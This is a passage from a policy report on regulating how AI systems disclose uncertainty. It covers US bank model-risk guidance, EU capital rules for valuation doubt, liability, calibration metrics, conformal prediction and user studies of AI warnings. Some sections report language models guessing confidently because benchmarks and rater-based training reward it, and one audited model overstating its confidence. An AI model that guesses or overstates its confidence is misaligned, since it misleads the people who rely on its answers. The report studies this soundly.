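| Serious defects | Restrict the model until someone fixes it, or reject it | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it |
| Independence | Validators should generally have no stake in the result | Challengers need enough independence to be objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |

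The word "uncertainty" appears only once in the 2026 guidance, in a warning about using a model beyond its intended purpose. Banks may still report ranges and make cautious adjustments, but they no longer have written instructions to show that they have accounted for uncertainty.

The new guidance comes closest to a duty of disclosure in its passage on informing stakeholders, which covers a bank that urgently needs to use a model before finishing its validation. The regulators did not define "relevant stakeholders", but the context suggests managers and staff who rely on the model. Neither the new guidance nor the earlier version requires a bank to tell a loan applicant that a model is unvalidated or that its result is doubtful.

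The new guidance also reaches fewer banks. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, gives the figure for the earlier guidance as $1 billion.

The regulators also stated that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. An examiner who objects to a bank's models must now base the objection on one of those grounds.

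The 2011 text was also only guidance, but Orrick reports that it led banks to spend heavily on validation and documentation. Orrick also reports industry complaints that examiners applied it more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule. General guidance can therefore change what firms do if they expect an examiner to ask about it and criticise a poor answer. In 2026 the regulators kept many of the general principles but gave up criticising banks for not following them.

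### Generative AI outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions such as moving money) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers older kinds of AI, such as a typical model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, but not a chatbot that explains the loan. The regulators added that each bank should use its own risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need.

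The exclusion may have removed less than it seems to, because the 2011 guidance covered only models with quantitative outputs. That arguably left out a chatbot's written answers, although the guidance called for rigorous controls on other methods too. American Banker accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects, but objects that the regulators removed the old framework for these systems without replacing it.

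They had promised to start work on a replacement. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, said the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on the management of models generally and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consulting firm's briefing, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, so the public does not know whether it will cover uncertainty.

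The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess "super intelligence", its term, following an executive order, for what the law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework mostly concerns generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

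Several of the OCC's suggestions resemble a duty to hand over. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may list the circumstances in which a person must review the system's work or suspend it, set performance thresholds that trigger escalation, and test its fallback for when the system fails. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. But the OCC created no new expectations for banks, and almost every suggestion contains the word "may" or "could".

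### Whether supervision still has force

Critics doubt that banks will do much about uncertainty if nobody can criticise them for ignoring the guidance. American Banker argues that many banks have an AI committee and a list of approved tools but can't prove that staff follow the rules. Agentic systems make this worse, because one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. Some politicians want more binding controls. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism, mainly because of cyberattacks rather than wrong answers.

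Defenders reply that examiners do not need a special rule to ask hard questions. Harker argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely. PYMNTS reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine inspections by June. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, can also ask about it. Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) that their umbrella group has published questions and risk categories for examiners to use.

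These replies show that examiners can find problems, but they are less convincing about whether examiners will act on them. In a bulletin on enforcement, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The OCC will also generally give a bank the chance to correct a problem before taking enforcement action. An examiner might reasonably press a bank whose doubtful model could cost it $500 million. But if the model gives thousands of customers wrong answers about their accounts, the harm to the bank may be too small to attract the same attention.

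### Making banks pay for uncertainty

European regulators use a different method, which reduces a bank's core capital when its valuations are uncertain but doesn't tell it which model to use. Banks record many investments at fair value, roughly the price they would get by selling today. For an investment that rarely trades, that price is an estimate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016) therefore requires banks to calculate a "prudent value" every quarter as well, which is the price they are 90% confident of getting or beating. They deduct the amount by which this falls short of fair value from their core capital, minus any allowance for the same uncertainty already made in the fair value.

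The rules separate several sources of doubt, including disagreement about market prices, the cost of selling, and the choice of model. For the choice of model, the bank values the investment with several reasonable methods and sees how far the results differ. Suppose it records a complex derivative at €100 million, and ten methods that it considers equally plausible give these values, in millions of euros:

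92, 94, 97, 99, 100, 101, 102, 104, 105, 106

Nine of the ten values are €94 million or more, so €94 million is the prudent value and the adjustment is 100 − 94 = €6 million. The bank adds up its adjustments of this kind and normally halves the total, because its valuations are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The derivative therefore reduces the bank's core capital by €3 million.

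The bank must replace that €3 million of capital or do less business, although it doesn't pay the money to anyone. If shareholders' money costs it 8 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the uncertainty costs it €240,000 a year. If better market data narrowed the range so that nine of the ten values were at least €98 million, the adjustment would fall to €2 million, the deduction to €1 million and the yearly cost to €80,000. The bank would therefore gain by buying the data for anything less than €160,000 a year, even if no regulator required it to.

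A bank that can't estimate the uncertainty at all must use a harsher default formula. For a derivative, it must deduct all the profit it has recorded but not yet received, plus 10% of the notional value, which is the sum used to calculate the contract's payments. If the derivative in the example had a recorded profit of €20 million and a notional value of €400 million, the deduction would be 20 + 40 = €60 million, 20 times what it would be if the bank could estimate the uncertainty.

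Banks with less than €15 billion of investments at fair value may use a simpler method, which is to deduct 0.1% of the total. A bank with €10 billion would deduct €10 million, whether its investments were government bonds or obscure derivatives. The method is easy to apply, but it gives the bank no reason to reduce its uncertainty.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the rules, admits that for most uncertain investments nobody can statistically achieve a specified level of certainty, such as the 90% target. The EBA (2015) chose a target anyway because it thought a number would make banks interpret "prudent" more consistently. Where data are scarce, a bank may use expert judgement to aim for the same level of certainty. It must tell its supervisor when it does so and, for model risk, compare the experts' adjustments with calculated ones each year to check that they are cautious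 enough. Banks still use this system, and the EBA's *Instructions for Reporting on Own Funds and Own Funds Requirements* (2026) refer to the same regulation.

EU law applies a similar principle to loans. A large bank may use its own models to estimate how many borrowers will default, and those estimates help determine how much capital it needs. The bank must add a margin of conservatism to each estimate to reflect its likely error, and the margin must be larger where the data or methods are worse.

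Suppose 2% of a bank's borrowers defaulted last year. The standard error of that rate is about 0.44 percentage points if the bank has 1,000 borrowers, and about 0.14 if it has 10,000. A bank that set its margin at one standard error would use a default rate of 2.44% with the smaller group and 2.14% with the larger. The bank with less evidence therefore needs more capital for the same loans, although its best estimate is identical. The law does not prescribe this formula, and the real error is larger because recessions make many borrowers default together.

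### Losses that fall on other people

A charge for uncertainty suits banks because both the uncertainty and the loss can be measured in money. The regulator can convert a range of prices into a deduction without deciding what a life or a reputation is worth. The bank also knows that a lower price is the more cautious estimate for something it owns. When it sells the investment, everyone can see whether the estimate was too high.

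The bank's shareholders are also the first to lose if it overvalues an investment. They may still take too much risk, because depositors, the deposit insurer or taxpayers bear some of the losses if the bank fails. The capital deduction corrects this by making shareholders put up more of their own money when values are doubtful.

Scan-reading software meets few of these conditions. Flagging more scans finds more cancers but sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests, so neither flagging more nor flagging fewer is cautious for everyone. A regulator could charge the provider a fee for each uncertain result, but would first have to put a price on a missed cancer. The provider could then decide that paying the fee was cheaper than improving the software, and the fee would not compensate harmed patients.

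Even within banking, the method works less well when a customer bears the loss. A higher estimate of default risk protects the bank, but if the bank also uses that estimate to decide who gets a loan, it will refuse some people who would have repaid. The bank loses a little profit on each refusal, but the applicant may be unable to buy a home. Charging the bank for uncertainty could make this worse, because the cheapest response may be to avoid applicants it knows little about.

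A legislature could most easily extend the charge to insurers, investment funds and other firms whose errors cost them money. Many of these firms already have a reason to measure uncertainty, so the legislature would need to show, as bank regulators can, that somebody else will pay if the firms fail.

### Liability after the harm

Opponents of a mandate argue that liability can deal with errors that hurt outsiders. If a company must compensate the people its system harms, it will want the system to abstain whenever the expected compensation exceeds the benefit of answering. The company can set a different threshold for abstaining in each use and change it as the technology improves, which a statute could not easily do.

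This works only if the company pays for most of the harm. Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. If the company keeps the full benefit of right answers but pays for only a third of the harm from wrong ones, it loses only three times as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one, and it will set the threshold at 75%. Its system will then give all the answers between 75% and 90% confidence that it should have withheld.

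Companies often pay for less than the full harm their AI systems cause. Some victims never learn that an AI system was involved, and others can't afford to sue. A disclaimer may also defeat a claim, as one helped to do in *Walters*. American Banker reports that software suppliers commonly limit their liability to 12 months of fees, while courts hold the organisation that uses the system responsible. A bank may therefore pay for an error that only the model's developer could have prevented. A large bank can negotiate better terms or change suppliers, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's terms.

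Insurance could help, because insurers that expect to pay for errors have a reason to charge less for systems that handle uncertainty well. But according to American Banker, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. A company without insurance may become more careful because more of its own money is at risk, but a small company may be unable to pay for its errors.

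Critics also object that compensation comes too late. Someone whom Michigan's benefits system falsely accused of fraud might have lost a home by the time any payment arrived. Defenders answer that liability also helps prevent harm, because a company that expects to be sued will take care. This is more plausible for a large firm whose errors are easy to trace, such as a bank that sends a payment to the wrong account, than for a public agency with legal protection from lawsuits or a chatbot whose small errors are spread among millions of people.

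Liability can even discourage a company from measuring uncertainty, as the reasoning in *Walters* suggests. Unlike a court, a bank examiner can ask for a bank's tests and records before any customer has suffered a loss, and a bank that has kept none will struggle to show that it is managing the risk.

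## Can uncertainty be measured well enough to write into law?

A bank examiner who finds a confidence score in a bank's records still has to check whether the score is accurate. A legislature would face the same problem if it required an uncertainty estimate with every output, or barred a system from answering when its confidence is below 90%. If the scores are too high, the system will give answers that the rule was meant to prevent.

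Uncertainty is easier to measure well in narrow predictive models, which choose from a fixed list of outcomes such as "tumour" and "no tumour", than in language models. A developer can compare a narrow model's confidence with the known outcomes of thousands of past cases. People ask a language model about almost anything, and usually nobody records whether the answer was right.

### Correcting a narrow model's scores

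A typical narrow model gives each possible outcome a raw score, *z*. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

If an AI model that reads scans gives "tumour" a raw score of 2 and "no tumour" a raw score of 0, the standard softmax formula converts those scores into about 88% confidence in a tumour. The formula doesn't ensure that the model is right about 88% of the time when it reports that confidence, and neural networks are often overconfident.

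Engineers commonly correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best fits the confidence to the outcomes on cases the model did not see in training. A temperature of 2 would cut the scan reader's 88% to 73%. With only two outcomes, temperature scaling leaves the ranking of the cases unchanged.

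Better ranking needs extra information, such as how much several copies of a model disagree. Rabanser gets this information with less computation by comparing versions of a single network saved at different points in its training. He also found that many uncertainty methods work less well when developers add noise during training to protect the privacy of people in the data. A hospital's AI supplier might therefore have to accept weaker privacy to get better uncertainty estimates, or the reverse.

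The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases. Suppose a scan reader gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, including 60 of the 200 it is least sure about:

| Bin | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
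|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident | 800 | 92.5% | 95% | 2.5 points |
| Less confident | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 percentage points. If the provider had put all 1,000 cases in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both have been 90%, and the ECE would have been zero. A law that set a maximum ECE would therefore also have to specify the bins.

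ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of stated confidence in language models, prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence.

The Brier score also rewards a system for ranking its outputs by how likely they are to be correct. A scan reader that gave all 1,000 outputs 90% confidence would score 0.09. One that gave the safer 800 outputs 95% and the other 200 outputs 70% would score a better 0.08, although both would have an ECE of zero. But the score depends on how hard the cases are, so a legislature could not sensibly set the same maximum for scans and loans.

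Measuring calibration takes more data than measuring accuracy, because predictions are grouped into bins by confidence and each bin has its own margin of error. If 70% of the predictions in a bin of 200 are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction makes a system list possible answers instead of giving just one. It guarantees that the list contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%, even when the model's confidence scores are wrong. For example, the developer of a skin-image program could calibrate the lists using 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, none of them used in training.

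1. For each case, the developer subtracts the program's confidence in the true diagnosis from 1. If the program gave the true diagnosis 70%, the shortfall is 0.3.
2. The developer sorts the 99 shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis with a shortfall of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a confidence of at least 15%.

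If the program gives melanoma 55%, a harmless mole 30% and nothing else more than 10%, the patient's list contains melanoma and a harmless mole.

The method works because the new patient's true diagnosis also has a shortfall. If the patient comes from the same population as the 99 past patients, that shortfall is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted error rate *α*, the developer takes the shortfall in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. A poor program can also meet the guarantee, but only with lists so long that they are of little use to a doctor.

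The lists offer a simple way to apply a duty to hand over, since the program could act alone when its list has one diagnosis and call a doctor when it has several. But the 90% guarantee applies to all the lists together, so the program can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a list with one diagnosis, and 80 of those lists are wrong. If only 20 of the longer lists miss the right diagnosis, 100 lists are wrong in total and the guarantee holds, yet the program is wrong in 16% of the cases it handles alone.

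The guarantee doesn't necessarily hold within each group of patients either. If 900 of the patients have lighter skin and 100 have darker skin, the program could miss the right diagnosis for 54 of the first group (6%) and 46 of the second (46%). The developer can calibrate each group separately, but needs at least nine past cases per group for a 10% error rate and 99 for a 1% rate. With fewer, the program has to list every diagnosis. No version of the method can guarantee a 90% chance that a particular patient's list includes the right diagnosis, unless the developer makes further assumptions about the data.

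The guarantee also lapses when new cases stop resembling the old ones. If a clinic buys a different camera and the program's confidence in the true diagnosis falls below 15% for a quarter of patients, a quarter of the lists will be wrong, with no warning on the screen.

Ordinary confidence scores have the same weakness. Suppose one in five patients whom a program scores at 20% at a specialist clinic has melanoma. General practitioners then use the program on patients whose odds of melanoma are ten times lower, but whose skin otherwise looks the same. Among those who score 20%, there would now be one patient with melanoma for every 40 without it, instead of one for every four. The program would still show 20%, but the real risk would be about 2.4%. The provider can correct the score with confirmed cases from the new setting, so a rule would need to require fresh tests whenever a system is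 moved to a new setting.

### Four ways to get confidence from a language model

A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. That probability depends on the wording as well as the fact, since a model can express one fact in many ways and the probability is divided among them. Later training can distort the numbers further. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. Outside testers often can't see the token probabilities of commercial models.

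Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any model and needs only one answer. An inspector could do it without the provider's help. But the percentage is itself generated text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect how the tester phrased the request.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that incompatible answers suggest the model has no stable basis for any of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

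Agreement does not prove that an answer is right, however. The same model, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", said two or three in all ten trials, though the answer is one. A check that compared two of those replies could easily have found them consistent.

A developer can also train a separate estimator to predict from the question or the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The estimator can take little compute to run, but training it requires thousands of answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. It may also fail on subjects missing from those answers, much as the skin program fails with a new camera.

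### Why models guess

Kalai and his co-authors trace false answers to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model has little basis for recalling one correctly if it has seen it only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong at this stage.

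Developers could use the second stage to teach the model to say "I don't know", but on most public tests even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

In the later journal version, Kalai and colleagues measured how much this penalizes a developer who tries to reduce guessing. They asked four models from late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Then they added a simple check in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores.

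| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it would have lowered every model's score in a ranking by accuracy. The experiment shows that the usual scores give companies a reason to reject such a check, though not that any company has rejected one for that reason.

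Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each question, the penalty for a wrong answer. The four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, unlike the small open models that Moon tested, but still not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

A regulator could test abstention by asking a model the same questions at several stated penalties for error and checking whether its errors fell as the penalty rose. The model would not have to state its confidence as a percentage. The main drawback, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be for them.

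Training can also change how often a model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some credit during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Those results came partly from mathematics problems, which a computer can mark automatically. Developers would find it harder to mark legal or medical advice this way.

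### How current models perform

Models are improving fast on tests that penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, launched one such test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It asks difficult factual questions without letting the model search the web. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. At launch, even the best models had only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

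In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but a net score of 46. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Error rate on answered cases | 7% | 24% |

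Fable 5.1 is more useful to someone who can check the answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon is safer for someone who can't. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 9 points instead of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon would still score above zero, while Fable 5.1 would score far below zero.

Legislators who use the term "hallucination rate" should also define it. Artificial Analysis defines it as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right. By that definition, Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, although only about a quarter of its answers are wrong. A law that capped the rate without defining it could be read as referring to either measure.

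Newer models do not always abstain more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer of the test's public questions than its predecessor and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was about the same as its predecessor's. Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model, scored 46 a month later, after a revision removed questions that had become too easy. The revision probably accounts for much of the difference. With a legal minimum of 50, the same model would have passed in September and failed in October.

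An AI system's stated confidence can be well above its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. In one set of 123 answers, a rule to withhold any answer with stated confidence below 90% would have withheld only five, four of which were wrong, and let through about 22 other wrong answers. The audit found that Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy.

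Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems and predict its chance of solving each. Its predictions averaged 61.7% across the 87 valid problems, but it solved nine (10.3%). The expected calibration error (ECE) was 51 percentage points.

Its predictions were still informative. It solved 5% of the problems to which it gave a 50% to 59% chance, but three of the eight in the 80% to 89% range. A randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. There were only nine successes, and predicting whether one can solve an open problem is different from judging an answer already given. But the result suggests that a rule could use a model's ranking of cases even when its percentages are far too high. For example,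 the rule could require a person to check the 20% of cases about which the system is least sure. However, such a rule would require the same number of checks whether the system was wrong 1% of the time or 30%.

Other tests have had better results. ConfidenceBench put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, had the worst score.

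Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was overconfident on SimpleQA when errors were heavily penalized. The two results don't conflict, because the models, questions and methods all differed, but they make it hard to certify a language model as "calibrated" without specifying the questions and the method.

### Long answers with many claims

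Most of these tests ask for one short fact, but people often ask chatbots for a summary, a biography or a treatment plan. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A 90% threshold for the whole answer would block it, but a 90% threshold for each claim would let all 20 through, with one expected error. For the whole answer to have a 90% chance of being right, each claim would need about a 99.5% chance.

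In practice the errors are rarely independent. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name may get the whole biography wrong. The claims also differ in importance. A wrong dose in a treatment plan matters more than a wrong date for the drug's approval. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats any answer with at least one falsehood as an error in its proofs, but says it would be natural to count the falsehoods.

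Besides answering or abstaining, a model can also leave out a doubtful detail, ask a question, or give a less precise answer, such as saying that a birthday is in autumn when it is unsure of the date. These choices are often better than refusing the whole request, but they make compliance harder to judge. For example, leaving out a doubtful side effect could mislead a patient as badly as inventing one. A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by applying the threshold only to listed kinds of claim, such as doses, legal deadlines and accusations against named people.

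### Judgements that have no percentage

Delacroix and colleagues object to putting numbers on some kinds of doubt, such as a doctor's doubt about whether to document possible domestic abuse. They accept a 70% likelihood of bacterial infection, because test results and symptoms can support that figure. But there may be no fact that makes one answer right about whether to document the possible abuse, in which case nobody could check whether a system's "70%" was calibrated.

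They add that most figures describe groups, while a doctor has to decide about one patient with a particular family and history. They would have the system suggest allowing more time to hear a patient's own account if the patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might point to abuse. For a school essay on a religious theme, the system could mark which of its comments concern writing errors and which depend on a contested cultural interpretation. They want professions to decide together how systems should express such doubts. In medicine, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates could agree on the wording and when it appears.

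Delacroix and colleagues offer a proposal but no experiment showing that it improves decisions. Auditing a suggestion to listen longer would also be harder for an inspector than auditing a percentage. But their argument limits what a mandate can reasonably cover. A legislature could require calibrated estimates for questions with checkable answers and, for the rest, a plain statement that the matter calls for judgement. Someone would then have to sort questions into these two categories, and providers would have an incentive to classify difficult factual questions as matters of judgement.

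### Evidence that would settle the question

Regulators could make progress by taking one use of AI at a time. For each use, they would need an agreed test set that includes incomplete and unanswerable cases, and a fixed rule for scoring errors and abstentions. Some questions should stay secret so that developers can't train on them. Leaks do not seem to have distorted the AA-Omniscience benchmark so far, since 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions. Regulators would also have to replace questions that became too easy, and adjust any legal minimum score each time they did.

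Test sets can't show what happens after a clinic changes its camera, so providers would also have to measure calibration in use. The system would log its confidence for each case, and someone would later record the outcome. To check that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, within 2 percentage points, a provider needs about 860 such answers with known outcomes. It would need another 860 or so for each patient group it wanted to check separately, and a new sample after each major update.

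Outcomes are easier to get in some fields than in others. An eye-screening company could pay specialists to examine a random sample of patients, including some the software cleared and some it declined to assess. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to a few of them as an experiment. Chatbot companies could have experts mark a sample of real answers, though users' privacy would limit how much of the results they could share.

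If the error rate at each confidence level stayed within an agreed margin across hospitals, patient groups and system updates, a legislature could reasonably write a percentage threshold for that use. If the confidence scores were reliable only for ranking cases from most to least doubtful, it could require people to review the most doubtful ones. If the scores were not reliable for either purpose, it could still require a system to stop under conditions that an inspector can check, such as a blurred photograph or a missing document.

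## Do people decide better when told how unsure a system is?

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate doesn't help if the person who sees it ignores it. A doctor who learns that an AI system is only 60% sure of its reading of a scan might order another test, accept the reading anyway, or reject a reading that was right.

Experiments on disclosure measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how reliable people say the system is. Reliance on wrong answers is how often people follow the system when it is mistaken. Decision quality is how often their final decision is right, regardless of the system's answer. Disclosure can improve one outcome and worsen another. For example, someone who becomes suspicious of every output will follow fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

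*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured reliance, but few measured whether people became sceptical of an answer or tried to check it. When a warning fails in a study that measures only reliance, researchers can't tell whether people missed it, read it but didn't bother to check the answer, or checked and found nothing. Studies of real customers or patients are rare.

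### Fixed warnings

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", on 186 medical students. For each of three ambiguous cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. The notice made almost no difference: students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when it was prominently displayed and 15.3% of the time without it.

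The notice had little room to reduce students' reliance on the advice, because they gave it only about half as much weight as people usually do in similar experiments. The result is also imprecise. The confidence interval is so wide that the notice could have more than halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial measured how readily students took advice, but not how often they accepted wrong advice.

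*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) examined people's reliance on good and bad advice separately. The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. People answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be right half the time. One group also saw a notice reminding them to verify the information. Another saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third got advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

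The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a notice | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Only the notice significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. Highlighting made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seemed to reject more correct advice. Some people may not have understood the highlighting, since the probability of a word is different from the probability that a claim is true.

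The notice did not significantly improve the balance on the bean-counting task, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. On the logic questions, people answered 36% correctly on their own and 46% after seeing advice. They could have reached 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the model's.

Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to protect even trained professionals from them. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. The trial did not include untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped, but it taught far more about AI than a one-line disclaimer could.

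People's own reports are a poor measure of whether a warning influenced them. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study by a school student, 52 people rated how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of short advisory texts. They gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, and 3.40 for texts with one in bold. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect. Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

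### Warning fatigue

The prediction of warning fatigue in New York rested on evidence from fields other than AI notices. In an earlier letter to the state Assembly, CCIA (2025) cited a field study of consent notices under European privacy law and a review of alarm fatigue among nurses.

The experiments on AI warnings don't settle the matter either, because they are too short. Kıyak and colleagues' students saw three cases and Bo and colleagues' participants answered four questions, whereas a regular chatbot user might see the same notice thousands of times. Bo and colleagues suspect that a fixed notice works best on new or occasional users. If they are right, such notices would be less useful in daily life than their results suggest.

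Fatigue could also affect uncertainty flags. If a flag appeared on every second output, people would soon treat it like a fixed notice. Flagging only the most uncertain cases could reduce this fatigue, but it leaves more of the system's errors unmarked.

### Doubt in the system's own words

A chatbot can express doubt about a particular answer by opening with "I'm not sure, but". An early experiment from 2023, which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, tested such phrases on 404 Americans, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight.

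People who saw the AI's answers with no expression of doubt were right 64% of the time, compared with 74% for people who had no AI. The AI apparently discouraged them from looking things up, since only 19% of them searched the internet themselves, compared with about 93% of people without it. When half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems" raised it only to 68%, which was not a significant improvement.

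The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. A calibrated system might therefore do better. But an exploratory breakdown of the results shows that people got fewer questions right when the system expressed doubt about a correct answer. The figures are the share of questions that people finally answered correctly.

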